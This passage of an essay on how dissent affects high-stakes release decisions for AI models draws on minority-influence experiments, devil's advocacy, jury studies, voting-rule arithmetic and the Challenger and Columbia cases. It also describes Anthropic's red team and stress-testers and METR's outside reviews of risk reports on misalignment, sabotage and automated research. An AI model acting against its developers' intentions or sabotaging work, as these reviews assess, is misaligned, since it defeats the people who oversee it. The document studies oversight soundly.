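Finally, people need a real chance to take part in the decision. In *Minority Dissent and Team Innovation* (2001), De Dreu and West surveyed self-managed teams in one study and cross-functional teams, whose members had different specialities, in another. In both, teams with more minority dissent produced more innovations, but only if their members participated heavily in decisions. These are correlations, and producing more innovations is different from making safer release decisions. The pattern is still plausible for labs, because a specialist who only sends comments can't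 answer objections to them during the discussion.

### From students to a release meeting

Most participants in these experiments were students who had never met, had little at stake and would not work together again. A release decision differs in ways that could make dissent more or less effective.

The most worrying difference for a dissenter is that colleagues have something to lose. Martin and Hewstone (2003) found that people thought harder about a message on legalising euthanasia, which did not threaten their interests, when it came from a minority. When the message supported a single European currency, which would have harmed their interests, they thought harder about it if it came from a majority. A delay can make a lab's employees miss a deadline or lose a bonus or months of work, so they may give little attention to one person who argues for it.

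Colleagues can also dismiss a strange result as a mistake. Mugny (1984) ran a version of Asch's task in which a minority changed people's private judgements. When he told participants beforehand that the task involved optical illusions, the minority lost all its influence, while the majority became more persuasive. Similarly, a team that already distrusts a dangerous-capability test may assume that the lone tester has misread it. The tester could reduce this risk by repeating the test, or having someone else run it, before the meeting.

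A dissenter may be more persuasive if the group sees them as one of its own. David and Turner found that minorities changed people's later private views only when those people saw the minority as part of their own group, although other researchers have found that outsiders can change private views too. An engineer who helped build the model might therefore persuade its other builders more easily than an outside evaluator with the same evidence could.

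High stakes could also help a dissenter. Martin and Hewstone expect people to examine arguments carefully when a subject matters greatly to them, whether a majority or a minority makes the arguments, and careful readers should respond to strong evidence. A student who changes their mind ten days after an experiment has no further vote, but release groups meet repeatedly, so a reviewer who is persuaded too late for one decision may have to judge another model within months.

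Much of this evidence is old. Prislin counted 238 studies of minority influence published from 1960 to 2011, with a peak in the 1990s, and only 33 more by the end of 2020. She says researchers mostly studied individuals because studying whole groups costs more and makes it harder to publish often. There is therefore the least evidence about people who know each other, argue face to face and then have to decide together.

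## Real dissenters and appointed devil's advocates

A lab can't count on someone in the room really objecting to a release, so it might appoint a devil's advocate to argue against whatever the group favours. The title comes from the Catholic Church, where one official argued against each candidate for sainthood. Varol (2018) notes that organisations now use devil's advocates to encourage debate and prevent groupthink. An appointed critic can attend every meeting and keep colleagues' goodwill, because they know the criticism is part of the job. For the same reason, they may take it less seriously.

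### The same arguments from two kinds of objector

Charlan Nemeth had argued that persistent minorities make people think more broadly. She and her colleagues ran two experiments to test whether a devil's advocate has the same effect. In the first, reported in *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* (2001), each participant considered how much compensation an injured person should get. The participant saw arguments that the researchers had written in advance and attributed to three other people. The first ballot showed that two of the three favoured low compensation, as the participant did. The third, "person B", either agreed with everyone else or argued for high compensation.

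Some of the participants who faced a dissenting B believed the dissent was sincere, while others believed the experimenters had asked B to play devil's advocate. B made the same arguments either way, so any difference in participants' reactions came from what they believed about B. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted these thoughts and separated participants' own ideas from paraphrases of the case material or of other people's comments, according to Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

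According to Varol's summary of this research, only real dissent increased original thinking. Groups with a devil's advocate showed hardly more of it than groups with no dissenter. The devil's advocate affected what people thought about mostly by prompting them to find more support for the view they already held, which Nemeth and her colleagues called cognitive bolstering.

Suppose a reviewer who favours a launch hears the appointed critic argue that the biology tests were too short. If a colleague really believed this, she might wonder what that colleague had noticed. Because the critic is only playing a role, she treats the point as a debating exercise and thinks of replies: the last model had the same tests, and the safeguards would catch most misuse anyway. She leaves the meeting with more reasons to launch and the impression that she has considered the other side. The group may be worse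 off than it would have been with no critic, because it now believes it has tested its decision.

Nemeth told Schlitz that someone who truly believes something different stimulates your own thinking, whereas you can't really argue with a person who is pretending. A group might avoid this problem by giving the role to someone who already agrees with the assigned position. The second experiment, reported in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), tested this by comparing a real dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one who agreed with the assigned position, one who disagreed with it, and one whose opinion nobody knew. This time the researchers measured the quantity and quality of the solutions people produced, which is closer to what a lab cares about than a list of thoughts.

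The real dissenter did better than all three. This is surprising in the case of the advocate who believed the argument, who was as sincere as the real dissenter and differed only in having been given the job. Assigning someone to object apparently weakens the objection. So if a first ballot reveals one reviewer with serious doubts, the chair should ask that reviewer to explain them, without introducing the explanation as the devil's advocate's turn.

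These experiments leave much unsettled, because a scripted person B can't answer questions, produce new evidence or refuse to move on, as a determined critic could in a real meeting. A devil's advocate can also be well worth having even if a real dissenter does better.

### Where assigned critics help

Management researchers had already reached more favourable conclusions about assigned dissent. They mostly studied two procedures for making plans. In devil's advocacy, some members of a group draw up a plan, others criticise it, and the group revises it in response. In dialectical inquiry, the critics must build a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the two sides then debate which assumptions to keep.

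Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared both procedures with ordinary consensus, in which a group discusses a problem until its members agree. Both procedures led to better recommendations and better underlying assumptions than consensus did. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to accept the decision and more eager to keep working together. A lab that adopts formal criticism should therefore expect some dissatisfaction, and shouldn't judge the procedure by how people feel after the meeting.

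Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than an expert's recommendation that nobody had criticised. Lab executives who receive a single safety report with no critique are in much the same position as the participants who saw only the expert's recommendation.

In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro had 25 groups use either devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry on a complex planning task. The devil's advocacy groups produced better assumptions but took longer to write their plans. Schweiger and his colleagues had found that dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions, so it is hard to recommend one procedure over the other. Because every group in Stone's comparison had some form of assigned dissent, the result cannot show whether either procedure is better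 than plain discussion.

The most useful experiment for settling the argument compared real dissent with assigned dissent. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) put 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations into groups of three. In some groups all three members had privately preferred the same option beforehand, and in others one member had disagreed with the other two. Half of the conditions also used a devil's advocacy procedure. The researchers then looked at what further information each group asked for, because groups that lean towards an option tend to request material that supports it.

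Real disagreement reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did. Lower confidence explained much of the difference. Groups whose members disagreed were less sure of themselves, which gave them more reason to look for evidence against their own view. An appointed critic may leave a group's confidence intact. The participants were working adults, whereas most experiments on dissent use students, so the result is easier to apply to a company.

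A later experiment found that real disagreement also improves the final decision. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hidden-profile problem like the one Stasser and Titus used. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the answer. Groups that disagreed found it significantly more often, even when every member's first preference was wrong. They did better still if someone started with the right one. One member disagreeing with the other two helped as much as all three disagreeing with one another.

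In the groups where everyone started out wrong, dissent made the discussion more intense, and the group found the right answer, which nobody had proposed. The dissenters did not win anyone over to that answer, since they had started out wrong too.

Schweiger and Schwenk found that assigned dissent worked better than little or no criticism, while Nemeth and Schulz-Hardt found that it worked worse than real disagreement. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because both can be true if an appointed critic is better than none but not as good as a colleague who really disagrees.

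Nemeth's finding that a devil's advocate hardly increased original thinking fits awkwardly with the gains over consensus, but the measures differ. A critic who goes through a plan line by line will catch weak assumptions whether or not anyone believes in the criticism, and the planners must then repair them. But people have to doubt their own view to think of a possibility that isn't in the plan. An appointed critic should therefore be fairly good at checking a safety report's calculations and stated assumptions, but poor at getting a committee to imagine a danger that the report leaves out.

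### Red teams

Frontier labs rarely appoint someone just to argue against a launch, but they do employ or invite people to look for problems. These people fall somewhere between a devil's advocate and a colleague who objects unprompted.

A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Its members have an assigned role, but they depend less than a devil's advocate on being seen as sincere. If a red-teamer gets a model to write a working cyberattack, colleagues can run the attack themselves, so it doesn't matter whether the red-teamer privately wants the model released. It is also harder for people to bolster their original view against a demonstration than against an argument. Colleagues can still disagree about how much the demonstration matters, and then it helps to have someone who is really worried.

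Anthropic has a permanent group of this kind. According to the company's *Frontier Red Team*, the group stress-tests AI systems to learn the full extent of their abilities. Anthropic picks the members and publishes some of their research. Their stated mission is to produce evidence of emerging risks and build prototype defences, so their work can support an objection, but they don't necessarily object themselves. Outsiders can seldom tell whether such evidence changed a release. When a lab restricts a model after a worrying test, the reason may be an employee's objection, a written rule or the executives' own first reaction.

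In September 2026 Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the consulting firm Accenture would red-team its models and test their safeguards from inside the company. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic is paying Accenture and has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Even if Accenture's staff are sincere, a firm that hopes to keep a large client has a reason to soften its objections.

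### Anthropic's internal reviewers

Anthropic also has an Alignment Stress-Testing team, which checks the company's arguments about safety. The team's leader wrote in *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy by then required internal review. In 2025 the team reviewed a pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4, which was already on sale, could cause a catastrophe by acting against its developers' intentions.

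The reviewers had all the information the report's writers had. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* says they checked the facts, redid some of the analysis and wrote a critique. They objected to some of the report's framing but agreed with its conclusion that the risk was very low. That agreement is a good sign that they were giving their own opinion, since a devil's advocate would have had to attack the conclusion too.

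The stress-testing reviewers still resemble Nemeth's sincere devil's advocate, who believed the argument but was also assigned to make it. Colleagues may discount the reviewers' criticism because they expect it. Anthropic also employs the reviewers, so it chooses them and can reassign them.

Anthropic published the critique where the report's readers could see it. The report team wrote that it largely agreed with the reviews but did not endorse every concern, and that more time for discussion could have resolved some of the disagreements. It published the report anyway because it thought the subject was too timely to wait for consensus. This is reasonable for a report, since readers can see the criticism and judge for themselves. A team could use the same reasoning to release a model, but then users would bear the risk while the disagreements remained unresolved.

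No release depended on the review. Anthropic (2025) had decided that Opus 4 did not reach the capability threshold that would require such a report under its policy, and described the exercise as a pilot for a possible future process. The process has since become more serious. Anthropic published a risk report on Mythos Preview, a later and more capable model, under the current version of the policy, and gave the internal stress-testing team the passages it had removed from the public version, so the team could judge evidence that outside critics do not see.

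Anthropic has also had Claude review the company's assessment of misalignment in its models, and included the review in the August 2026 edition of its *Risk Report* (2026). Claude may well spot errors that people miss, but it is hard to think of a less independent reviewer, since Anthropic trained Claude and the assessment is about Claude models.

### METR's outside reviews

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, also reviewed the 2025 pilot report. It had an unredacted version, could request information from many parts of Anthropic, and had no financial relationship with the company. Like the internal team, it disputed some details but accepted the conclusion.

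METR criticized a later report much more harshly. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) replied that the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff about using the model, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". And it thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up AI research well before it can do all of it.

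METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. METR's staff were free to decide that Anthropic had the right answer for bad reasons, which a devil's advocate can't do. People have more reason to worry about a reviewer's disagreement when they know the reviewer was free to agree.

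The criticism seems to have had an effect, but only on the report. METR reviewed the original version and also published an *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make. In March, METR (2026) had similarly reviewed two versions of a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and expected the public text to move closer to the later one. But Opus 4.6 was already on the market. METR may have persuaded Anthropic to describe the risk more carefully, but that is different from persuading it to release a model later or with more safeguards.

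Anthropic's control over these reviews has changed with each arrangement. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company had the right to veto their review or redact any of it. It did neither, and their conclusions stayed the same. That month, six METR staff began working in Anthropic's offices on new terms. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their findings (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it may still require them to leave out certain sensitive material (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

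### The November 2026 disagreement

METR's most consequential disagreement with Anthropic so far is about the speed of AI research. In its public Risk Report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had access to the private version, which was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But the private version also included the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

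METR used the private report's figures to calculate the speed-up implied by one of the company's leading indicators, and got 1.97 times, which is 1.5% below two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. That seems right, because someone who reads "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily picture 1.3 or 1.5.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading METR's findings and Anthropic's policy, writing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

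On the same day, METR published a wider study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or three times. METR disclosed that its team was not unanimous. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Outsiders therefore can't check much of the evidence behind METR's opinion, which makes that opinion easier for a sceptic to dismiss.

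Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who was by then its Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His opinion matters more than most because he shares the final say on the company's risk assessments. But he did not say he had changed his mind, and according to the private report, people at Anthropic already suspected in August what METR argued in November. METR seems to have done more to make an internal doubt public than to persuade anyone inside the company. That can still affect later releases, because understating the next estimate would be more embarrassing for Anthropic. No public account links the review to a changed release decision.

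METR's independence also has limits, most of which it disclosed itself. It took no payment for the study, but it used Anthropic's models for free. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked the member's work. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR also acknowledged it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. That risk can give even a sincere evaluator a reason to withhold some criticism.

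The newer arrangement might let outside reviewers object in time to affect a launch. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic describes METR's new access as similar to an employee's and expects embedded evaluators in general to follow deployment decisions as its staff make them. An evaluator who hears about a weak test two weeks before a launch can raise it while the launch team still has time to run a better one. The evaluator would still need somebody at Anthropic to agree, because it has given outside reviewers access and a right to publish, but no vote.

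## What one vote is worth under different decision rules

Unlike Anthropic's outside evaluators, a member of a deciding committee has a vote, which can stop a release even if the member's objection persuades nobody. How often it does so depends mainly on the decision rule. A vote is pivotal if changing it alone would change the outcome.

### How often one vote decides

Suppose a committee of five is deciding whether to release a model. One member objects, and each of the other four independently favours release with probability 0.9. Under majority rule, the objector's vote changes the outcome only if the others split two against two. That split can happen in six ways, each with probability 0.9² × 0.1² = 0.0081, so the objector has about a 4.9% chance of changing the decision.

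If release needs all five votes, the objector's vote is pivotal when the other four all favour release, which has a probability of 0.9⁴ = 0.6561, or 65.6%. With the same evidence, the objector is more than 13 times as likely to decide the outcome as under a simple majority. If release needs four votes, the objector's vote is pivotal with a probability of 29.2%.

The default matters just as much. If the model ships unless all five members vote to stop it, the objector's vote is pivotal only when the other four object too, which happens once in 10,000 cases. People could call either this rule or the previous one "unanimity", so an employee needs to know what happens when the committee disagrees.

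An advisory vote cannot decide a release by itself, because the decision-maker may overrule the advice. Suppose a member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has a 4.9% chance of deciding what the group recommends, and the chief executive follows its recommendations 80% of the time. The member then has about a 3.9% chance of deciding the release.

### What a veto costs

A member with a veto can also stop a safe model by mistake. Suppose each of the five members independently objects to a dangerous model with probability 0.6 and to a safe one with probability 0.1. If one objection is enough to stop a release, a dangerous model is released only if no member objects, which has a probability of 0.4⁵, or 1.0%. But a safe model also needs all five members to approve, and the probability of that is only 0.9⁵, or 59.0%.

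| Objections needed to stop a release | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One (each member has a veto) | 99.0% | 41.0% |
| Two | 91.3% | 8.1% |
| Three (majority rule) | 68.3% | 0.9% |

If 5% of models are dangerous, 1,000 models include 50 dangerous ones and 950 safe ones. The single veto would then prevent about 15.4 more dangerous releases than majority rule, and cause about 381 more needless delays. That is about 25 extra delays for each extra dangerous release prevented, so the single veto is better only if a dangerous release is more than about 25 times as harmful as a needless delay.

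For the harms that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls severe, the cost is probably that high. A $100 billion disaster costs 25 times as much as a $4 billion delay, and few delays would be that expensive. For lesser harms, the veto is harder to justify. The break-even figure also falls as dangerous models become more common, from about 129 if 1% of models are dangerous to about 5 if 20% are.

A lab that thinks a single veto would cause too many needless delays could require two objections to block a release, so that a dissenter needs one ally, instead of adopting majority rule. In this example, moving from majority rule to two objections adds about six needless delays for each dangerous release it prevents, and moving from two objections to one adds about 81. Requiring two objections is therefore the best of the three rules if a dangerous release is between 6 and 81 times as bad as a needless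 delay.

### When everyone reads the same report

These calculations assume that members make their mistakes independently, but members of a release committee usually read the same test results. Suppose the shared tests miss the danger in a quarter of dangerous models, and nobody objects to those. For the rest, each member objects with probability 0.8, so each still objects to 60% of dangerous models overall.

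The single veto now stops only 75.0% of dangerous models, compared with 70.7% under majority rule, because members tend to miss the same ones. If members still make independent mistakes about safe models, the veto is justified only when releasing a dangerous model is at least as bad as about 176 needless delays, up from 25. If false alarms also come from the shared tests, the veto causes fewer extra delays, because members tend to object to the same safe models. If all five members always agree, the decision rule makes no difference.

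Shared evidence also changes what one independent person's vote is worth. If the other four members always vote together and favour release 90% of the time, the fifth member's vote is never pivotal under majority rule but is pivotal 90% of the time with a veto. Much the same happens when members speak in turn and copy one another in an information cascade. A veto is therefore most valuable when held by someone who has evidence the others lack, such as a tester who ran a separate experiment.

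### What happens to lone jurors

The arithmetic treats votes as fixed, but people change their minds or give in during discussion. Juries provide the best evidence about this because researchers can compare the first ballot with the verdict. *The American Jury* (Kalven and Zeisel, 1966) used interviews with jurors from 225 trials and found that the first-ballot majority got its verdict more than 90% of the time. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 206 studies and concluded that later research supports roughly the figure Nemeth gave, about 90%.

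Discussion may still matter. Some juries talk at length before they first vote, so members may already have influenced one another by then. Devine and colleagues describe a 1984 experiment by Stasser and colleagues in which two members of a jury's majority sometimes argued for the other side. Whether jurors changed their minds depended on how many arguments they heard for each verdict, not on how many people had originally supported it. A majority may win largely because it has more people to think of arguments.

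Devine and colleagues also pooled results from juries whose initial split was known. Of 25 twelve-person juries that began 11 to 1 for conviction, 23 convicted, two hung (failed to agree) and none acquitted. Of 17 that began 10 to 2, 11 convicted and six hung. In six-person juries, a lone supporter of acquittal prevented a conviction in 17% of 164 cases, usually by hanging the jury, and two supporters prevented one in 55% of 365. Most of these were mock juries, which hang more often than real ones, but the results suggest that a lone dissenter is much more likely to block a decision than to reverse it. If a lab can't release a model until a committee agrees, blocking the decision is enough to delay the release.

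Procedure can give a small minority more influence. Kameda and Sugimori (1995) set up six-person mock juries, split four to two, in a death-penalty case. Half of the juries first met in groups of three, with both minority members in the same group, where they outnumbered the third person. These juries never chose the death penalty and usually deadlocked, whereas juries that met as a whole usually chose it. A lab that has small specialist groups discuss a model before the main meeting might strengthen or suppress an objection, depending on how it groups people.

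The burden of proof may help dissenters too. MacCoun and Kerr (1988) combined 12 studies and found that initial two-thirds majorities won 94% of the time when they favoured acquittal, but only 67% when they favoured conviction. The law requires jurors to acquit if they have a reasonable doubt, which makes acquittal easier to defend. Someone who opposes a release would have a similar advantage if its supporters had to show that the model was safe.

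This advantage may be weaker when the stakes are real. Waters and Hans, in *A Jury of One*, analysed 367 felony trials in four American courts. Large majorities on the first vote got their verdict 89% of the time when they favoured conviction and 87% when they favoured acquittal. *Hung Juries*, an account of the same research project, reports that more than 12% of juries with a large initial majority for conviction ended up acquitting. If 89% convicted, at most 11% could have acquitted, so the two analyses probably counted majorities differently.

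Waters and Hans also asked jurors what verdict they would have reached alone. On their most conservative measure, 38% of juries included at least one person who privately disagreed with the verdict. *Revisiting the Unanimity Requirement* (2005) lists only Louisiana and Oregon as allowing non-unanimous felony verdicts at about that time, so felony verdicts in these courts had to be unanimous, and a juror who disagreed could have blocked the verdict.

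Most jurors who disagreed with the majority did not hold out. Of the 167 who would have acquitted when the majority wanted to convict, 35% held out and hung the jury. Of the 184 who would have convicted when the majority wanted to acquit, only 12.5% did. Some who gave in may have won a compromise on the charges, and others may have told the researchers the view they held before the discussion. Even so, the 65.6% calculated earlier is a ceiling, because it assumes the reviewer is certain to use a veto. If only 35% of objectors held out, the chance of one blocking a release would fall to 23%.

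### Whether the majority has to listen

A decision rule can also affect how seriously the majority takes a dissenter. For *Inside the Jury* (1983), Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington recruited 828 people from Massachusetts jury pools and formed them into 69 juries of twelve. Every jury watched the same filmed re-enactment of a murder trial, in which a man had stabbed another outside a bar and claimed self-defence. The researchers told 23 juries that all twelve members had to agree, 23 that ten had to, and 23 that eight had to. Saltzburg (1985), in *Understanding the Jury with the Help of Social Science*, gives the results:

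| Votes needed for a verdict | Average discussion (minutes) | Hung juries | Manslaughter verdicts | Second-degree murder verdicts | First-degree murder verdicts | Average holdouts when the jury reached a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve | 138 | 3 | 7 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten | 103 | 0 | 5 | 13 | 5 | 1.61 |
| Eight | 75 | 1 | 8 | 13 | 1 | 2.89 |

The decision rule had little effect on the most common verdict but greatly changed the discussion. Members of small factions spoke less when the majority could outvote them. Moss (1984), in *Book Review*, adds that in more than 30% of the juries that had to be unanimous, the final verdict differed from the one a faction of eight had supported earlier. If eight votes had been enough, those juries could have stopped at a different verdict. Juries under the unanimity rule also made about a quarter of their corrections of factual or legal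 errors after one faction had reached eight members.

Hastie and his colleagues thought the first-degree verdicts were mistakes that a longer discussion would have prevented. Saltzburg was not convinced, because he thought the evidence could reasonably support any of the verdicts and the juries needing ten votes happened to start with more supporters of first-degree murder. Ten of those juries started with at least four supporters, and four of the ten returned that verdict. Five of the juries that had to be unanimous also started with at least four, and none returned it. If the rule made no difference, all four verdicts would still fall among the ten-vote juries by chance about 15% of the time.

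Saltzburg also suspected that jurors who knew unanimity was normal might have thought the experimenters wanted them to stop as soon as they had enough votes. A judge could have told them to hear everyone out first. If the chair of a release committee did the same, a dissenter would get some of the benefits of a unanimity rule without having a veto.

Devine and colleagues counted 11 studies of jury decision rules and judged that the rules have a small but real effect on outcomes, probably only when the evidence is fairly balanced. A release committee would not need a special rule to stop an obviously dangerous model, but the rule could matter when test results are ambiguous.

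### Why a reviewer might not use a veto

A juror may have a reason to vote against their own evidence even without social pressure. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) pointed out that when a conviction must be unanimous, a juror's vote matters only if everyone else votes to convict. If the other eleven are voting on their own evidence, their agreement is strong evidence of guilt, so a juror with private doubts may conclude that convicting is safer. When all the jurors reason this way, unanimity can lead to more wrong convictions, and adding jurors can make this worse.

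The same reasoning applies to a release that any of five reviewers can veto. In the earlier example, 5% of models are dangerous, so the odds of danger are 1 to 19. A reviewer who sees a warning sign multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.1, or 6, and gets a 24% chance of danger. But the reviewer's objection matters only if the other four approve. Each approval multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.9, and four approvals bring the chance of danger down to 1.2%. If a dangerous release is ten times as bad as a needless delay, a 24% risk justifies an objection but a 1.2% risk does not.

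If every reviewer stayed silent for this reason, approvals would contain no information, and it would make sense to object again. In equilibrium, each reviewer objects about 48% of the time when they see a warning sign. The committee then stops 81% of dangerous models instead of 99%, and still delays 22% of safe ones. A rule requiring two objections does better on both counts, and at these costs it gives reviewers no reason to hide what they saw. With twelve reviewers each holding a veto, the share of dangerous models that gets through rises from 19% to 23%.

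Few reviewers will do this calculation, but many people think, "If everyone else is happy, I'm probably wrong." Waters and Hans found that dissenting jurors who gave in were less certain of their votes than those who held out. Those who gave in also more often felt they had too little time to express their views, so careful reasoning about other people's evidence probably isn't the only reason they gave in.

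In *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997), Peter Coughlan replied to an early version of the argument by adding two features of real juries to the model: jurors can communicate before they vote, and a jury that fails to agree causes a mistrial. Under certain conditions, jurors then do best to vote honestly, and unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule. Similarly, reviewers in a lab can compare their evidence before voting, and an objection usually leads to more tests rather than a permanent ban on the model. A reviewer therefore has less reason to suppress a doubt than a juror whose vote would set a defendant free.

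Communication helps only if people share what they know. Feddersen later studied how voting rules affect people's incentives to talk, and he said that unanimity doesn't seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought (Chen 2002, *Judging the Jury Vote*). Hastie's unanimous juries did talk for longer, but a long discussion can still leave out a fact that only one person knows. Reviewers with a veto therefore also need to write down their evidence before the discussion.

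### When several labs can release

A veto can block only one company's model. If several labs have models with the same dangerous capability, the public gets access to it as soon as one of them releases its model. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies situations like this, in which any one of several well-meaning groups can take an action that affects everyone. The group that acts is likely to be the one that most overestimates the benefits, which the paper calls the unilateralist's curse.

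If each of N groups independently has probability p of wrongly acting, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For five labs that each wrongly release a model with probability 0.2, this is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If a dissenter at one lab had a veto and never missed a dangerous model, the chance that one of the other four released it would still be 59%. Reducing the chance of error at all five labs to 5% would lower the risk much further, to 23%.

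The labs' mistakes are not really independent. The labs may use similar tests and miss the same danger, which would make it more likely that several release and less likely that exactly one does. Competition could also make a second lab more willing to release after the first has. A veto can still be worthwhile in either case, because it may delay public access or prevent the most capable version from becoming available. But an executive can use the same arithmetic to argue that waiting achieves little, and if every lab's executive accepts that argument, all five will release.

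Bostrom and colleagues recognised that a veto creates the same problem in reverse. When any one of several people can stop a project, the most pessimistic person decides, even if that person is wrong, as when the five-person committee stopped 41% of safe models. One remedy they suggest is that, before acting alone, people ask what the evidence would imply if everyone else disagreed. Feddersen and Pesendorfer worried about this reasoning. In the five-reviewer example, it does reduce the total loss from mistakes under the veto rule, but requiring two objections to stop a release reduces that loss much further.

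For several labs, the equivalent would be a joint decision. Bostrom and colleagues suggest a majority vote among those able to act. They cite the American biologists who paused research on recombinant DNA in 1974 until a conference could agree on safety guidelines. The pause held until the conference in February 1975. A lab's dissenter could argue for a similar agreement, but a vote inside one company cannot create one.

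Bostrom and colleagues also concede that much historical progress came from people who defied the majority, a point that *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses against their conclusion. But they suggest that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action too much. AI labs have commercial reasons to release their models, so they are less likely to be too cautious.

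## What decided six high-stakes cases outside AI

In theory, a veto is worth many times more than an ordinary vote. Real dissenters also have to deal with customers, chains of command and plans already under way. Six well-documented decisions from spaceflight, foreign policy and drug regulation give some idea of how much these pressures matter. For each decision, it helps to ask whether the dissenters believed their objection, whether anyone backed them, what would happen if nobody acted, who had to prove their case, and what formal power the dissenters held.

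### Challenger and Columbia

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the boosters, and the engineers feared that cold rings would seal too slowly to hold back hot gas. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been 53°F, and the forecast for launch time was about 26°F.

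The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* contains participants' testimony about the teleconference that followed. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, said the coldest flight had left jet-black grease between the O-rings. Someone replied that gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F. When NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, still recommended against launching below 53°F.

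At first that was enough. George Hardy, a senior official at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said the recommendation appalled him but that he would not recommend launching over the contractor's objection. This gave Thiokol something close to a veto, but its managers, not Boisjoly, decided the company's position.

Those managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, walked up the table to sketch the joint again and stopped when he saw he wasn't getting through. Boisjoly tried once more with photographs. By his account, no engineer spoke in favour of launching. A senior manager then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat", and four managers agreed to recommend the launch.

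Lund later said that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that this was impossible. Any proof that all the seals would fail would have been wrong, because five of them held during the flight.

When the teleconference resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay after the call. But the two most senior officials responsible for the launch never heard about the engineers' objection. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, phoned one of them that night about the ships that would recover the boosters and didn't mention the seals. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

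On 16 January 2003, foam from the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank hit the shuttle's left wing during launch. No camera had a clear view of the damage. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA and contractor staff asked three times for pictures of the shuttle in orbit. Taking them would have required military help.

NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it, after the military had started to prepare. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, had asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for the pictures, and none knew of one. She did not ask the engineers analysing the damage. The engineers then heard that they would have to show a "mandatory need", a term most of them could not define for the board. They wanted the pictures to find out how bad the damage was, but first they had to show that it might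 be bad enough to justify taking them.

Rodney Rocha, who helped lead the engineers, wrote an email calling the refusal "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)". He printed it and showed it to a colleague, but did not send it because he didn't want to jump the chain of command. The next day, someone in another department offered to pursue the request for him. Rocha declined because he thought managers would refuse again without firm evidence.

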